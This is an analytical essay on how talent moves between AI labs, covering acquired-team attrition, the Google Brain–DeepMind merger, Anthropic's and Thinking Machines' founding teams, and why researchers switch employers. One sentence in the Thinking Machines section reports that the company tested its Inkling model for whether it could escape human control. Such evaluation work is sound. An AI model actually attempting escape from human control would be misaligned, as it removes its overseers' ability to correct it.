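A company can bring in a whole team by buying the team's employer, but that doesn't make the team stay. *Organizational Mismatch* (J. Daniel Kim, 2020) used US Census records to compare employees of acquired high-tech start-ups with the buyers' regular hires. *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* (Somers) reports that 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience.

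A company loses working relationships faster than it loses employees. If people decided independently whether to leave, two acquired colleagues would have a 45% chance (0.67 squared) of both still being there after a year, compared with 77% for two regular hires. In practice, colleagues often leave together and continue their partnership, perhaps at a competitor.

Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike regular hires, don't choose their employer. A later article, *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024), names the founders' departure and forced integration or relocation as important influences on whether people stay. Some who leave start companies that compete with the buyer.

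The inventors who remain may also get less done. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that inventors from acquired companies were less productive than inventors at companies that had not been acquired. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Kapoor chose the subject after noticing that the technology of promising start-ups seemed to stall once a larger company owned them. Weaker incentives could explain this, since inventors can see how their work affects a small company's value more easily than a large one's.

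Acquired inventors did better when their company was large relative to the buyer, the two companies had similar routines, and their skills overlapped moderately. Moderate overlap may help because people with nothing in common struggle to understand each other, while people with identical skills have little to teach each other. But buyers don't choose companies at random. If they tend to buy just after a breakthrough, the inventors' performance would have declined somewhat even without the acquisition.

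### Google merges Brain and DeepMind

Google had two leading AI groups until 2023. Google Brain, based in California, had done most of the work on the Transformer. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was best known for AlphaGo and AlphaFold. In 2022 the two groups published separate large language models, Brain's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google appeared to have fallen behind.

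On 20 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge to become Google DeepMind. He argued that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis took charge, and Jeff Dean, a founder of Brain, became Google's chief scientist.

The merged lab announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Google's headline comparison showed Gemini Ultra scoring 90.0% on the MMLU exam and GPT-4 scoring 86.4%, but the two models were tested with different methods. When both were given five worked examples and answered once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Google had roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

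How long Google took to lead after the merger depends on the ranking. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in the public voting on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) in August 2024, after 15 months. Gemini 3 Pro set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025, after 31 months.

The merger's effect on Google's delay and later recovery is hard to separate from the effect of compute. By the usual formula, PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Chinchilla about 6 × 10²³. Their total is about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so pooling the compute from both runs would not have been enough to match it. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times as much as PaLM. An increase that large should produce a far better model even if the reorganisation achieves nothing.

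The merger stopped two groups with separate plans from competing for the same chips, which money alone might not have done. The groups had also belonged to the same company for nine years and, according to press reports, had started building Gemini together before the announcement. That probably made their merger easier than most acquisitions, and easier than the experimental merger Weber and Camerer tested using strangers and photographs.

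### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 after disagreements over the company's direction. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues from OpenAI. One of them, Tom Brown, had been the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei had been the last. Five of the ten people who wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" later worked at Anthropic, including Jared Kaplan, its first author.

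So the group took with it a method for planning large training runs and experience of carrying one out. Its members also had years of practice at working together, which Jaravel and colleagues' results suggest is valuable. But they gave up OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million, about an eighth of the $1 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. In the terms of the research on analysts, they moved with colleagues but to an organisation with hardly any capabilities yet.

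Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. A year later, Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in the voting on Chatbot Arena. By then Amazon had committed $4 billion to Anthropic, and Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion. A team with a good record had persuaded investors to pay for the compute it lacked, so Anthropic's history is poor evidence that a team can lead without much money and better evidence that a team can attract it.

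OpenAI's history after the split suggests that its success depended more on the organisation than on the people who left. It lost its head of research and the lead author of GPT-3, yet it released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Enough people, code and experience must have stayed to build both. The departures may still have hurt OpenAI, since nobody knows what it would have built if the group had stayed, or whether it would now face such a strong competitor.

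### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Most of her five co-founders had also worked at OpenAI. That July the company raised about $2 billion in what was then a record seed round, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026). This was 16 times Anthropic's first round, but training had become much more expensive. OpenAI was on course to spend $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, and at that rate $2 billion would last less than three months.

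The founding team soon began to break up. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Lilian Weng followed them in July. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) reports that two of the six co-founders remained and that 13 of the 42 founding members had left. The company had lost 31% of its original people but 53% of the possible pairs among them, which fell from 861 to 406. A headcount can understate the damage because it doesn't count lost working relationships. The 53% figure exaggerates the damage, though, since many of the pairs had probably never worked closely together.

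Weng's reasons had little to do with pay or compute. Her farewell letter said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. OpenAI then confirmed that she would lead a team working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI. Huxiu argues that she wanted to keep doing research but give up a co-founder's unlimited responsibility, which would explain why she left one demanding company for another. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) similarly contrasts the pressure of a start-up with OpenAI's more structured environment. An established lab can offer a senior researcher a job with limited responsibility, which a start-up often can't, however much money it has raised.

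The company's first product was Tinker, a service for customising open models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. In July 2026 it released its own large open-weight model, Inkling, which Ghaffary (2026) describes as an attempt to balance cost and performance. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Raschka reports mixed benchmark results and says early post-training used data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

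Willison quotes Thinking Machines as saying that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company recommends it as a base for customers to customise with Tinker. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4* reports that the model was "materially below frontier capabilities" in the company's tests of whether it could escape human control.

Thinking Machines had $2 billion and a group of experienced people from OpenAI, but it did not reach the frontier, and the group did not stay together. It is still too soon to call this a failure. The company released a model 17 months after its founding, while Anthropic took about two years, and a company that sells customisation may not need the best model.

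Former OpenAI colleagues founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines, but the two companies have had different results, which suggests that moving as a group isn't enough to determine how a new lab does. The results may differ because Anthropic's founders had already built GPT-3 as a team and agreed on what to do next, but that explanation is easy to come up with in hindsight.

### Why researchers move

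Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes a small group of people who can choose among the leading labs. Some move for offers that are hard to refuse, or for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public. Some also expect AI to automate more of their work and want to earn as much as possible while their skills are scarce. But researchers told Axios that they also care about access to computing power, influence over what the lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own approach. Mission matters too, and a source told Axios that Amodei worries about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money.

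Enough money does move some researchers, though a common view in the industry is that the best will avoid a less advanced lab even if it pays more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. He thought they believed OpenAI had the better chance of building superintelligence. Several OpenAI researchers joined Meta within weeks, but some of Meta's recruits soon left again, a few of them for OpenAI, which suggests that Altman was partly right.

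A researcher who turns down the larger offer may still expect to earn more. Suppose a lab that is behind offers $10 million in cash, and a leading lab offers shares worth $5 million. A researcher who expects the shares to triple in value would expect to make $15 million at the leading lab. So researchers who seem loyal to a lab's mission may sometimes be investing in the company they think is most likely to win.

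Past success helps a lab recruit. A lab that has used money from its good models to buy more chips can offer researchers those chips and shares that have been rising in value. The people it hires then help build the next model. A leading lab's excellent team may therefore be partly a result of its lead.

The cycle doesn't keep everyone from leaving. In the summer of 2026, Google lost two of its most prominent researchers. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic, which probably had less compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. OpenAI keeps losing senior people as well. Its data centre chief left around the end of August, after the company divided most of his job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

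People who move between labs spread knowledge, and sometimes vocabulary. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple is suing, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If that is true, knowing a few of a company's internal terms could help an outsider ask much better questions.

### Cases that point the other way

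Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Thinking Machines are three of the best-known examples, largely because of what happened next, so they can't show how often mergers or group departures succeed. A group that left a lab together and ran out of money after a year would attract much less attention. The three companies also started at different times, with different amounts of compute and different goals, so none can serve as a comparison for another.

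Inflection AI gives good reason to doubt that moving a team to a richer company is enough to produce a leading lab. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 and raised more than $1 billion. In March 2024, he and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. The analysts who did best after a move were those who went with colleagues or to a stronger firm, and Inflection's staff did both. Yet Epoch AI considers Google's and Meta's labs much more advanced than Microsoft's. Suleyman has said that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited the size of the models it could train until late 2025, so the team may not have been able to make full use of Microsoft's chips.

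xAI is the best counterexample to the idea that a lab needs people who already know each other. Musk recruited its founding team from several companies and universities, and about two years later Grok 4 ranked first. A team of relative strangers with enough chips could therefore reach the front faster than Anthropic's founders had, though it joined the race later and could copy more of what others had learned.
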